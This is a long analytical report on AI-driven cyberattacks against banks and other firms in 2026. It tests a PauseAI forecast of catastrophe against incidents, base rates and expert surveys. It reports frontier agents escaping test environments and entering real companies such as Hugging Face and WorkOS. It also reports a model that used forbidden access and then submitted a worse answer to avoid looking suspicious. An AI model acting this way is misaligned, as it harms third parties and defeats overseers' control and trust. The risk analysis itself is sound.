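A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes the summer's cases as the first publicly confirmed instances of frontier models "autonomously launching unauthorized attacks on real people and companies". Juhan Lepassaar, head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, disagrees with that description, saying in ERR News' *EU cybersecurity chief* that AI agents "are not conscious and do not act independently". In his view, people set the goals and built the frameworks, and were careless or gave the agents too much freedom. He also suspects that company heads who warn of losing control are trying to shift their own responsibility onto others.

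Crisanto and colleagues agree with Lepassaar about motive, writing that the OpenAI incident does not indicate that frontier models can develop malicious aims of their own. They also caution against generalizing directly from it to AI products that anyone can buy, because OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power. But they are more worried than Lepassaar about what an agent can do with a harmless goal. With enough time, permissions and access to outside systems, it may cross security boundaries, harm third parties and move beyond effective human oversight. They therefore advise financial firms to assess the whole system around a model, not just the model.

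Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, sees autonomous action by AI as the central threat. He told the news agency AFP on 15 September that humanity was "losing control" of AI and warned of agents able to "enter any company", according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He called the destruction of humanity an extreme case, but said even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious.

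Lepassaar and Bengio could agree on most of the facts. People gave the agents their goal, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI described the incident as a warning that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The two men differ over whether developers have the means to control such agents, and Lepassaar says developers have all the tools they need.

He is right about the tests that Irregular ran, where closing an internet connection would have been enough. He is less convincing about OpenAI's, because the agents got out of a test environment that had no direct internet access by design. The missed warnings were a human failure, which supports him, but OpenAI concluded that the problem was as much about alignment as security. Nobody can yet guarantee alignment by configuring a system more carefully.

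Bengio's phrase "any company" also goes beyond the evidence. Claude got in through weak passwords and similar basic flaws, and Gemini used a guessed password and exposed login details. Hugging Face was a harder target, but it detected the intruder and removed it. Bengio also has a stake in the argument because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a safer kind of AI. It received 300 million Canadian dollars in public funding the day after he spoke to AFP.

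None of these agents is known to have entered a bank's systems, though one could do so by accident. A test's invented bank might share a real bank's name, or a real bank might install a package that an agent had published. The danger to any single bank seems small. The agents were trying to get test answers, not to steal money or cause an outage, so a bank they entered would probably lose data but keep working. The summer's cases do not show that AIs "behaving badly" could stop payments.

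### Black October

Fournes's interview followed a month of attacks that people in the security industry called "Black October". Anadolu's article, reprinted as *PauseAI Başkanı Fournes, bankaları aylar içinde yapay zeka saldırısına karşı uyardı*, credits the name to the security company Wiz. *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint, credits it to unnamed pundits.

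On 30 October, Wiz listed nine victims, all platforms on which programmers build or run AI applications, from Fireworks AI on 6 October to Northflank on the day of publication. It later added five more, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The attackers mostly wanted the digital keys that the platforms' customers use to pay for AI models. A thief can use a stolen key to run a model at someone else's expense or sell the access.

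Wiz followed two of the stolen keys. In both cases somebody tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft, then waited days before using it heavily. One key received about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices. Smaller customers were also affected. Colin Parsons, the founder of a start-up, woke one Saturday to about 50 emails and $449 in charges for AI services, Mint reports. Zeabur, one of the platforms, announced that it would close because of its incident.

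There is limited evidence that AI carried out the "Black October" attacks. Only three of the platforms, Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp, reported signs of a "swarm of agents". Wiz found no vulnerability common to all the incidents and too little evidence to blame one group for them.

Warp, which makes a tool for writing software with AI agents, gave the fullest account of the three. It noticed the attack on 23 October and announced it on 26 October, according to Menow's *Warp signale un incident de sécurité exposant des journaux d’agents IA*. The attackers got in through one of its suppliers. They may have seen records of what customers' agents had decided and done, but nothing published shows that they took passwords or source code.

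TecnoAndroid's *Warp violato via fornitore* reports that Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd, estimated that about 1 per cent of users might be affected. Warp has at least 800,000 users, so that would be about 8,000 people. Lloyd blamed "a swarm of agents" using a very sophisticated technique. He may well be right, but he made the claim at the start of an investigation and published no technical details. Warp also had a reason to describe the attacker as formidable, because it had just lost customers' data.

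OpenCode's co-founder, Dax Raas, said the attack never paused and that his company needed agents working day and night because the attackers had them. Given the attack's pace, it is reasonable to infer that the attackers used agents, but people working in shifts with ordinary automated tools can also attack around the clock. AI's part in Black October is therefore suspected at three platforms and unknown at the others.

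The break-ins at these platforms, which aren't banks, show how attackers can use access stolen from one company to get into another. According to Infobae, Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, said that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers reach Cursor, which makes programming tools. He called this preliminary, and neither company has confirmed it. If he is right, a bank whose programmers used Cursor could have been exposed by a break-in at a company it had no contract with.

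### Binance, Capcom and spoiled food

Anadolu reported three other incidents alongside Fournes's remarks. The largest was at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which, according to Anadolu, said about $6.34 billion in digital assets had been affected. That would be more than four times the roughly $1.5 billion that thieves took from Bybit in February 2025. The figure is best treated as unconfirmed, because "affected" could mean stolen, frozen or only exposed, and Anadolu gives neither a date nor a breakdown.

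At Capcom, a Japanese video game maker, intruders gained access to information on about 11.8 million customers. In Europe, hackers remotely changed the temperature settings of commercial refrigeration systems, and food spoiled. Of the three cases, this is the only one with physical damage and the closest to Fournes's concern about essential services, though Anadolu does not report that anyone went short of food.

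Anadolu found no established role for AI in the refrigeration attacks and reports none for Binance or Capcom. AI may still have played a part, because investigators usually see only what an intruder did on the victim's computers, and a command looks the same whether a person or a program entered it. Hugging Face recognised an AI agent from its behaviour but learned which model it was only because OpenAI came forward. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, there is no supplier who could identify it.

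Researchers occasionally get a closer look at how attackers use AI. Mint reports that Sophos, a security company, gained access to systems used by a Russian-speaking ransomware group called Aurora and watched the group come to depend on AI. Aurora first used AI to build its tools and later to look for ways into more accounts on networks it had already entered. Over the year it moved from models such as Anthropic's to open-weight models, including China's Kimi.

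Sherri Davidoff, founder of the consultancy LMG Security, sees the same trend in a quarterly poll of her peers. Almost none of them had seen signs of AI in attacks a year earlier, but by autumn 2026 they saw them routinely. The poll may exaggerate the increase, because her respondents earn their living dealing with break-ins and now know to look for AI, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

### A flaw in most of the world's websites

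On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities. Operators of millions of sites then had to install the patches before attackers exploited the flaws, the race that supervisors had described in the summer.

US authorities told companies that could not patch immediately to take their websites offline. Mint reports that some government sites in Canada, Belgium, France and the Netherlands went offline. Amazon said that attackers were already trying to use the flaws.

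Many people feared a mass takeover of websites, but nobody had reported one by late October. The patches and shutdowns may have worked, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than expected. Some intruders may also have got in unnoticed and waited. It is unknown what part AI played in finding the flaws or in the attempts to exploit them. Mint mentions the flaws alongside the growing number of bugs that AI discovers, but does not say that AI found these.

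Most of the known harm in those first days came from precautions. That is better than a wave of break-ins, but it shows that a warning alone can lead public services in several countries to close on the same day.

### Two free hacking tools

The best evidence of misuse in these months concerns two open-source programs, Cairn and ARTEX. Each gives an AI model a goal and lets it plan and carry out an intrusion. Security staff use such programs to test their own networks.

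Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September. They gained access or took data at ten of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated and has moderate confidence that the attackers were gathering intelligence for China. Most of the targets were chip and manufacturing companies, defence bodies or human rights groups. At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million members' records.

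Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran the whole campaign. The operator often typed little more than the target's web address and a one-line goal. But people still did some of the preparation. One task came with details of the target's network and several shared passwords, which somebody must have collected beforehand.

All 25 operations ran on Chinese models, 13 on GLM-5.2 and the rest on two versions of DeepSeek V4. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had both fallen well short of finishing AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", yet such models helped breach half of a list of real organisations. This is probably because the attackers did not need to take over a whole network and many of the victims were easy to break into. The flaws were familiar ones, such as weak passwords and old, unpatched vulnerabilities. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity.

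The delay between closed and open-weight models is roughly how long a well-defended bank has before the best attacks become cheap. Organisations with weak passwords don't have that time, because the models that were free to download in the summer were already enough to break into them.

ARTEX spread faster. Its author published it on 26 July, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). After CrowdStrike linked it to a crime in October, the author denied involvement and withdrew the code, but other people had already made more than 12,000 copies.

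A group that CrowdStrike links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, mostly government and defence bodies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of them. That is under 5 per cent, against about half in the Cairn campaign, but the two are hard to compare because CrowdStrike counted only organisations where it could confirm activity after the break-in. Microsoft described another attack in which an agent went from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. Google's researchers still consider attackers' use of these tools unsophisticated, though effective.

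ARTEX also caused an accident. On 6 November WorkOS, which provides services to software developers, confirmed that a security researcher's agent had left its test environment, entered one of the company's internal sales applications and obtained customer data. The researcher deleted the data. WorkOS admitted its own security failings and was slow to notice the intrusion. Unintended actions by AI agents are therefore no longer a problem only for the large AI developers, since anyone with a copy of such a tool can cause them.

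### Banks and other financial firms

On 7 October CrowdStrike reported that someone, probably after money, had used ARTEX to break into a South Korean finance company. This is the closest case to the attack that Fournes predicted. Mint, apparently describing the same crime, reported that it affected South Korean banks and that data on about 68,000 people was stolen. AI's part is confirmed, but neither account mentions any interruption to the firms' services. The break-in was of the same kind as the data thefts from financial institutions in Latin America, in which hackers had used Claude and Grok.

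In the same month, large US banks found AI agents in their customers' accounts. Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*, which summarises an Axios report, names JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley among the banks trying to contain the risk. Customers had given the agents their login details, which most banks' rules forbid, so these were not break-ins. Some agents rang call centres or appeared to do things their users had not asked for. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced a ban on outside agents in customer accounts.

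Senator Bernie Sanders responded with "Pause AI NOW!" and said that agents were acting in people's accounts without their authorisation. His statement did not distinguish between access to the accounts, which the customers had given the agents, and the agents' later actions, some of which the customers may not have approved. Common Dreams does not report that any customer lost money.

Banks can't easily tell a customer's helpful agent from one that has misunderstood its instructions, or from a thief's, because all of them log in with the right password. If millions of customers use agents, banks may see more unintended autonomous actions through customer logins than through break-ins. The likely harm is a wrong payment from one account at a time, unless many customers use the same faulty agent.

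On 13 November, four days after Fournes's interview, the FBI reported that some intruders using ARTEX had gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Khaleej Times. Privileged access is the control that administrators have. It does not by itself let an attacker move a bank's money, but gaining it that quickly leaves security staff little time to respond. A bank that plans to switch systems off at the first sign of trouble has to notice that sign within a few hours.

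Several financial firms then reported break-ins within ten days:

- Best Egg, a US online lender, disclosed on 24 November that intruders had stolen identity details and the numbers of accounts from which customers repay their loans.
- BRED Banque Populaire, the French bank that shut down its own online services after an attack on 1 December, said the attackers had exposed customers' personal data and account numbers.
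- Azalea Investment Management and UOB Kay Hian, two capital markets firms in Singapore, lost customer data but said their assets were safe. Singapore issued an alert to its financial sector on 3 December.

Khaleej Times describes these cases in an article about AI cyberattacks but does not report that AI played a part in any of them. AI's role is unknown, and criminals were stealing such data long before these AI tools existed. The stolen details could still help later AI-assisted fraud, because a caller using a cloned voice is more convincing if they have the right account number.

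The same article describes a bank theft that required little skill. A business of Australia's Bendigo and Adelaide Bank had 1,598 accounts with the password 123456 in March 2023. Intruders got into about 257 of them and made roughly A$490,000 in transactions. The bank had to reimburse customers for the A$140,110 it could not recover, and in November 2026 it was also fined A$8 million. The theft did not require AI, but the agents in the Cairn campaign looked for weak passwords like this one, and an agent can try far more banks than a person can.

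By early December 2026, no bank was publicly known to have lost services because of an AI-driven attack. The South Korean case involved AI, but no outage was reported. BRED chose to take services offline, and no role for AI was established. An outage caused by an AI-driven attack could have gone unidentified because AI's role is hard to prove, but a long outage at a large bank would probably have been noticed, whatever its cause.

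In the table, "confirmed" means that the victim, an AI developer or an investigator has stated AI's part as a finding.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Harm | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests | Data and credentials reached | Confirmed, unintended |
| May | Three companies, during a test of Google's Gemini | Systems entered | Confirmed, unintended |
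| July | Hugging Face | Internal data and credentials reached | Confirmed, unintended |
| Disclosed 5 August | Unnamed company, during a test of Meta's model | Systems entered and reportedly altered | Confirmed, unintended |
| August and September | 19 organisations attacked with Cairn | Access or data theft at ten | Confirmed misuse |
| Reported 7 October | South Korean finance company | Customer data stolen | Confirmed misuse |
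| October | Customer accounts at large US banks | No losses reported | Confirmed, agents let in by customers |
| October | Websites that use PHP | Some sites offline as a precaution | Unknown |
| October to early November | At least 14 AI development platforms, including Warp | Keys and data exposed, customers billed | Suspected at three, unknown at the rest |
| Reported by 9 November | Binance, Capcom, European refrigeration | Assets affected, customer data accessed, food spoiled | Unknown |
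| Confirmed 6 November | WorkOS | Customer data obtained, then deleted | Confirmed, unintended |
| 24 November to 3 December | Best Egg, BRED, Azalea, UOB Kay Hian | Customer data exposed, BRED's online banking shut by the bank | Unknown |

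## What a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year means

Nothing that had happened to a bank by early December 2026 was a catastrophe in any ordinary sense, so Fournes's 50 per cent must refer to something considerably worse. It is hard to say how much worse, because he gave Anadolu neither a definition of catastrophe nor a method for his estimate, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. But an outsider can choose some definitions, look at how often such events have happened, and work out what 50 per cent would imply.

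### Three thresholds

Any of these would be possible to check afterwards:

- A cyberattack stops most card payments or bank transfers in a country for at least three days.
- A single cyberattack causes losses of at least $10 billion worldwide.
- A single cyberattack causes losses of at least $100 billion worldwide.

The losses have to come from a single attack because, if yearly totals counted, ordinary cybercrime would already make a normal year a catastrophe. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

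Fournes also spoke of a catastrophe related to AI. A fair test would require the victim, a government or an investigator to say that AI carried out a substantial part of the attack. This test would miss some real cases, because AI's role is hard to prove, but a looser one would include any attack in which a criminal used a chatbot to write an email.

| Event | Country's payments stopped for three days | Loss | AI's part |
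|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | No | About $1–4 billion | None |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | No | About $10 billion | None |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, July 2024 | No | Over $5 billion for the 500 largest US companies | None, and not an attack |
| Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, disclosed November 2026 | No | Over €100 million | Unknown |
| BRED, December 2026 | No, one bank's online services for about two days | Not known | Unknown |

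The theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French bank, is the largest recent bank loss covered here. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Siber pandemi korkusu* reports that attackers fraudulently transferred more than €100 million. That is about a hundredth of the $10 billion threshold.

WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. The loss figures for both come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report by Halstead and Righetti (2026). For NotPetya, the report relies mainly on a study that found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight firms and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down the supply chain. Together these come to $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. A cruder calculation, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives only $2.6 billion. NotPetya may have been the costliest cyberattack ever, but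 whether it passes the $10 billion test depends on the method and on whether the losses are adjusted for inflation.

Older damage estimates vary even more widely. At a US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Anyone betting against Fournes on a loss threshold would first have to agree with him on whose estimate to use. The payments threshold is easier to settle because everyone in the country would know if it had been met.

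### How often it has happened

Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms that each cost at least $1 billion between 2009 and 2025, and put the yearly chance of such an attack at around 13 per cent. Only NotPetya cost about $10 billion, and one attack of that size in 17 years works out to about 6 per cent a year. No attack in the table cost close to $100 billion or stopped a country's payments for three days.

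Seventeen years without a $100 billion attack doesn't mean that the chance of one was zero. If the chance had been 5 per cent a year, there would still have been a 42 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. At 50 per cent a year, that chance would have been about 1 in 131,000. Fournes must therefore think that AI has raised the risk.

A 50 per cent chance of at least one event in a year corresponds to an average of about 0.69 events a year. Attacks of about $10 billion have averaged 0.06 a year, so AI would have to make them roughly 12 times as frequent to reach that rate. Attacks of $1 billion would have to become five or six times as frequent.

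Some evidence suggests that attacks in general are becoming more frequent. Cyprus Mail's *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability* (2026) reports that Christodoulos Patsalides, the governor of Cyprus's central bank, cited about 800 publicly disclosed attacks in 2025 that were political or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. In the euro area the number rose sixfold, to nearly 200. Part of the rise may come from more disclosure. Even if all of it is real, a doubling in three years is far less than a twelvefold increase, and the number of attacks is weak evidence of how large the largest will be.

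The record of 2009 to 2025 may also be a poor guide because both worms came within two months of each other and used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. The record therefore contains one bad year that followed one leak, rather than two independent accidents. This helps Fournes's case somewhat, because if the worst years come when powerful tools suddenly reach many people, an open-weight model with the hacking ability of Mythos could have a similar effect to the leak.

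Luck also kept the losses down. A researcher found WannaCry's built-in kill switch by registering a web address seven hours into the attack, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of either worm could have cost on the order of $100 billion in 2017, though they think better security would make losses that large harder to cause today.

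### "Within months" and "within a year"

Tekin opens by saying that banks could come under attack within months, but the 50 per cent refers to a year. These are very different claims if the chance stays the same from month to month. On that assumption, a 50 per cent chance of getting through a year without an event means that the chance of getting through *t* months is 0.5 to the power of *t*/12. The chance of an event in that time is one minus this.

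The table compares this with a sceptic's estimate of 5 per cent a year. In the last column, the chance for the year is still Fournes's 50 per cent, but the danger is assumed to double every six months.

| Time from the forecast | Sceptic, 5 per cent a year | Fournes, constant rate | Fournes, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 months | 1.3% | 16% | 9% |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 29% | 21% |
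| 12 months | 5% | 50% | 50% |

If the risk is constant over the year, Fournes's figure of 50 per cent means that the catastrophe probably won't come in the first six months. On the same assumption, someone who thought it more likely than not within three months would have to put the chance for the year at about 94 per cent or more, and Fournes did not say anything like that.

The weeks without a catastrophe between Fournes's interview and early December are almost no evidence against his estimate. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that Fournes and the sceptic are equally likely to be right, and a month passes without a catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, Fournes's estimate gave that outcome a 94.4 per cent chance and the sceptic's gave it 99.6 per cent. The odds on Fournes fall from 1 to about 0.95, so the reader's confidence in his figure should drop from 50 per cent to just under 49.

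A year without a catastrophe would be better evidence. Fournes gave it a 50 per cent chance and the sceptic gave it 95 per cent, so a reader who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should still give Fournes's a probability of about 34 per cent. A catastrophe within the year would be much stronger evidence, because Fournes thought it ten times as likely as the sceptic did. It would raise the reader's confidence in his forecast from 50 to 91 per cent.

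His condition that nobody intervenes makes the test harder to apply. If governments or AI companies take any new precautions before November 2027, he could say these prevented the catastrophe. It would be fairest to count only the international halt he asks for as an intervention, since companies and governments were already taking smaller steps when he spoke.

### Why the rate may not be constant

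Fournes probably had in mind a risk that rises during the year, rather than a constant rate. In *PauseAI Başkanı Fournes, bankaları aylar içinde yapay zeka saldırısına karşı uyardı*, the 50 per cent figure appears in the same sentence as his worry that some laboratories are trying to build AI that does research independently. He says there will be an "intelligence explosion" if they succeed. Someone who expects that would put most of the danger late in the year.

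If the risk doubles every six months, as in the last column of the table, the chance of a catastrophe in the first three months is only 9 per cent. Six months without a catastrophe would also be less reassuring than at a constant rate, because the chance for the remaining six would be 37 per cent rather than 29 per cent. The six-month doubling time is invented. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles faster, every 4.7 months, but nobody knows how an increase in ability translates into an increase in catastrophes.

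The rate could also fall. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model better at finding and exploiting flaws to raise the risk of worms for two weeks to three months, while users are still installing patches. Like Hultquist, they think defenders may benefit once AI-checked software replaces older software, which they expect to begin after 6 to 12 months. On their view, the risk rises with each such model and then falls as users install patches. But if each new model arrives before users have finished patching against the last one, the rate could stay high for the whole of Fournes's year.

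### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a large survey of experts on AI risk, conducted by the University of Queensland and MIT. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, each rating only the risks they knew about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in the category that includes cyberattacks.

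For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or the collapse of infrastructure in several countries. In one scenario, governments and organisations added no new measures against AI risks, which is close to Fournes's condition.

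In that scenario the average chance of catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" was 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 15.1 to 27.5. It fell to 12 per cent if governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. A 21 per cent chance over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year if the risk is the same each year, which is close to the imaginary sceptic's 5 per cent. Fournes's rate of 50 per cent a year would give 97 per cent over five years.

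The comparison is rough because the experts' category also covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Their figure for cyberattacks alone should be lower. Harm from an AI that nobody intended to use for an attack falls in a separate category, "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5 per cent. The two categories overlap, so it would be wrong to add their figures.

Some experts also seem to have read the loss threshold as a running total. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed the "$20b per year catastrophic economic impact level", a figure apparently reached by spreading $100 billion over five years. An expert who believed this would give a high probability because, on this reading, the catastrophe was already happening. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes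 higher odds than forecasters with a good track record do. But the experts answered before Mythos existed, and some might give higher figures now.

The survey gives no probability of a catastrophe in banking. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists finance among the three most vulnerable, with information and national security. Vulnerability here means how much a sector depends on or comes into contact with AI, and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong. The experts considered finance especially vulnerable to fraud, attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems. The sector they agreed was extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks was national security.

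The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) calls AI a severe threat to finance and other sectors, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. That figure covers catastrophes of any kind, not only a financial collapse. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research. Saeri and colleagues say the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the results.

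### Forecasts of worms and other attacks

The estimate closest to Fournes's comes from a much smaller survey. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record, how likely it was that a data-destroying worm would cost at least $10 billion in 2026. Assuming no further progress in AI, the median expert put the chance at about 12 per cent and the median superforecaster at about 5 per cent.

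They then asked the respondents to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop the most powerful kind of exploit within three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. The experts' median rose to 41 per cent and the superforecasters' to 15.

When the report came out in July 2026, Halstead and Righetti did not think this condition had been met, because nobody had publicly released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that it will hold in the coming year can average the two answers, which gives 26 per cent from the experts and 10 per cent from the superforecasters. Even a reader who is certain it will hold gets at most 41 per cent.

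The question covered only worms, so including other kinds of attack would raise these figures somewhat. But each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the numbers as orders of magnitude. Based on the survey, 50 per cent looks high but not absurd for a $10 billion attack, and would be easier to defend for a $1 billion attack.

Lloyd's, the insurance market, estimated that a worldwide ransomware attack would cost $85 billion, $159 billion or $193 billion in three different scenarios, but it did not estimate how likely such an attack is. Halstead and Righetti take about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today. A $100 billion attack would come close to that limit, and giving it a 50 per cent chance of happening within a year would require much stronger evidence than anyone has published.

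Forecasting websites, which combine many people's probability estimates, have produced lower numbers. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks that disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026, and a two-hour outage or a loss of just over $1 million could be enough. The crowd's last forecast was 4 per cent, and no such attack happened. However, that forecast was made when little of the period was left, and an attack by ordinary criminals would not have counted.

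Two older questions on the website Metaculus also ended with "no". dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and the crowd gave it about 1 per cent. The crowd's forecast for Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) was 0.4 per cent.

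These results are weak evidence about late 2026, when the models were far better. They also don't show that the crowds were well calibrated, because even an event with a 20 per cent chance probably wouldn't have happened. Metaculus forecasters were more worried about the longer term. In autumn 2025 they gave a 40 per cent chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or cause $200 billion in damage before 2032. Spread over roughly six years, that is about 8 per cent a year, and it includes malfunctions unrelated to hacking.

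### The case that the warnings overstate the danger

In a Politico article that ekriti.gr reported in Greek, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, says that many predictions of doom, including those of the leading AI laboratories, completely ignore how hackers behave and what they can do. Even if a test shows that a model can take over a network, somebody would still have to want to use it to cause a catastrophe.

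Most attackers want money or information. The thieves who took €100 million from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa needed a payment system that worked. Spies want to stay unnoticed, and a country would notice if its payments stopped. The events of 2017 also support Hutchins. The leaked American exploits were available to everyone, but Halstead and Righetti point out that no lone hackers or small groups launched a significant worm with them. Only North Korea and Russia did.

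Critics can object to the scale as well. According to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week, 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. Critics can also point out that earlier warnings with short deadlines, Meindertsma's in 2023 and that of the 93 per cent of security experts, did not come true.

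The best reply is that attackers' behaviour depends on what they can do. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of computers. They largely stopped as better security made writing worms too difficult, and there is no strong reason to think such people no longer exist. If AI makes it easy again, some of them will probably try. Hackers had only a few months to use the tools leaked in 2017 before patches made them much less useful, so their restraint that year may have been partly due to a lack of time and skill.

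A catastrophe could also happen without anyone intending it. NotPetya's makers wanted to hurt Ukraine, but much of the cost fell on companies elsewhere. A less skilled attacker with a powerful exploit would be even more likely to lose control of it. Some criminals are already interested in the systems that matter most to banks. According to Türkiye Gazetesi, India's cybersecurity agency has warned of a group called Crafty Falcon that uses publicly available AI tools to attack financial companies and their payment infrastructure.

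This reply works well against anyone who thinks a catastrophe will never happen, but it is a weaker defence of a 50 per cent chance within a year. For Fournes to be right about the timing, someone has to get hold of a strong enough model and either use it destructively or lose control of it, and the resulting attack has to get past the defences of many organisations at once, all before November 2027.

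Hutchins also complains that constant warnings cause "doom fatigue", which keeps people from taking useful steps such as installing security updates. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, agrees that AI brings major risks and leaves little time to deal with them, but sees no use in starting a new panic every other week. They may be right about the effect on the public, though ekriti.gr gives no evidence of it. But a tiresome warning can still be true, and even the critics in the article accept that the newest models are uniquely powerful hacking tools.

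## Autumn 2026: a pause in AI development and the other proposed remedies

Fournes's 50 per cent figure assumed that nobody intervenes. He wants an international agreement that would halt the development of ever more powerful general-purpose AI but allow research on specialised systems to continue. PauseAI's French branch called a march in Paris for 14 November, five days after the interview, to demand such a treaty. The planned route ran from the US embassy to the Chinese embassy, according to *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026).

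### What the treaty would forbid

The most detailed version of the plan is a proposal dated 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024). Every UN member state would sign the treaty, and an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of models. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters, took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or was expected by its makers to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

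By 2026 the leading models were far more capable than GPT-4. In a version dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) instead asks for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", a phrase that does not specify how powerful a system must be to be covered.

The treaty's effect on banks would depend on where it set the limit. If it only forbade going beyond the best existing model, developers behind the leaders could continue until they caught up. Open-weight models would then improve while the best models available to defenders did not, which is the worst combination for a bank. A fixed limit for everyone would stop the trailing developers too. Anadolu's paraphrase of Fournes is consistent with either version.

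The halt would have no end date. PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* rejects a six-month pause and proposes waiting for a good enough consensus that people know how to build aligned AI and can do so carefully and democratically. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen.

### A ban on models that already exist

PauseAI also asks governments, on its cybersecurity page, not to allow the training of models that can find zero-days. If governments had adopted this rule when GPT-4 was the best model, it would have come before the danger. Since then, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have both found zero-days, and Crisanto and colleagues note that even the older Claude Opus 4.6 could do so. PauseAI does not say there whether companies would have to delete such models, so the most natural reading today is that the rule would ban training their successors.

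The zero-day ban would be hard to apply. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* points out that Mythos's hacking ability was a by-product of general progress, which also made the model better at patching flaws. A regulator would have to judge a model before it existed, and would probably end up limiting something measurable, such as computing power. A limit low enough to be safe would stop most new general-purpose models that write code, so in practice the ban would be much the same as the general halt.

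The ban proposed on the cybersecurity page also conflicts with the treaty proposal's exemption for specialised AI. A system built only to find flaws in banking software would be narrow enough to qualify for the exemption, but the ban would cover it. PauseAI could resolve this by proposing to let defenders use such systems under strict control.

As a fallback, if a company does train a dangerous model, PauseAI wants it to test the model thoroughly, guard its parameters, and use it to help software makers patch their flaws before any release. Anthropic did much of this with Mythos Preview in April, but PauseAI was still alarmed. *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* describes a test in which Mythos found the correct answer through access it should not have used, then submitted a slightly worse one to avoid looking suspicious. Giving defenders early access to a model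 does not prevent this kind of behaviour.

### What a halt would do for a bank

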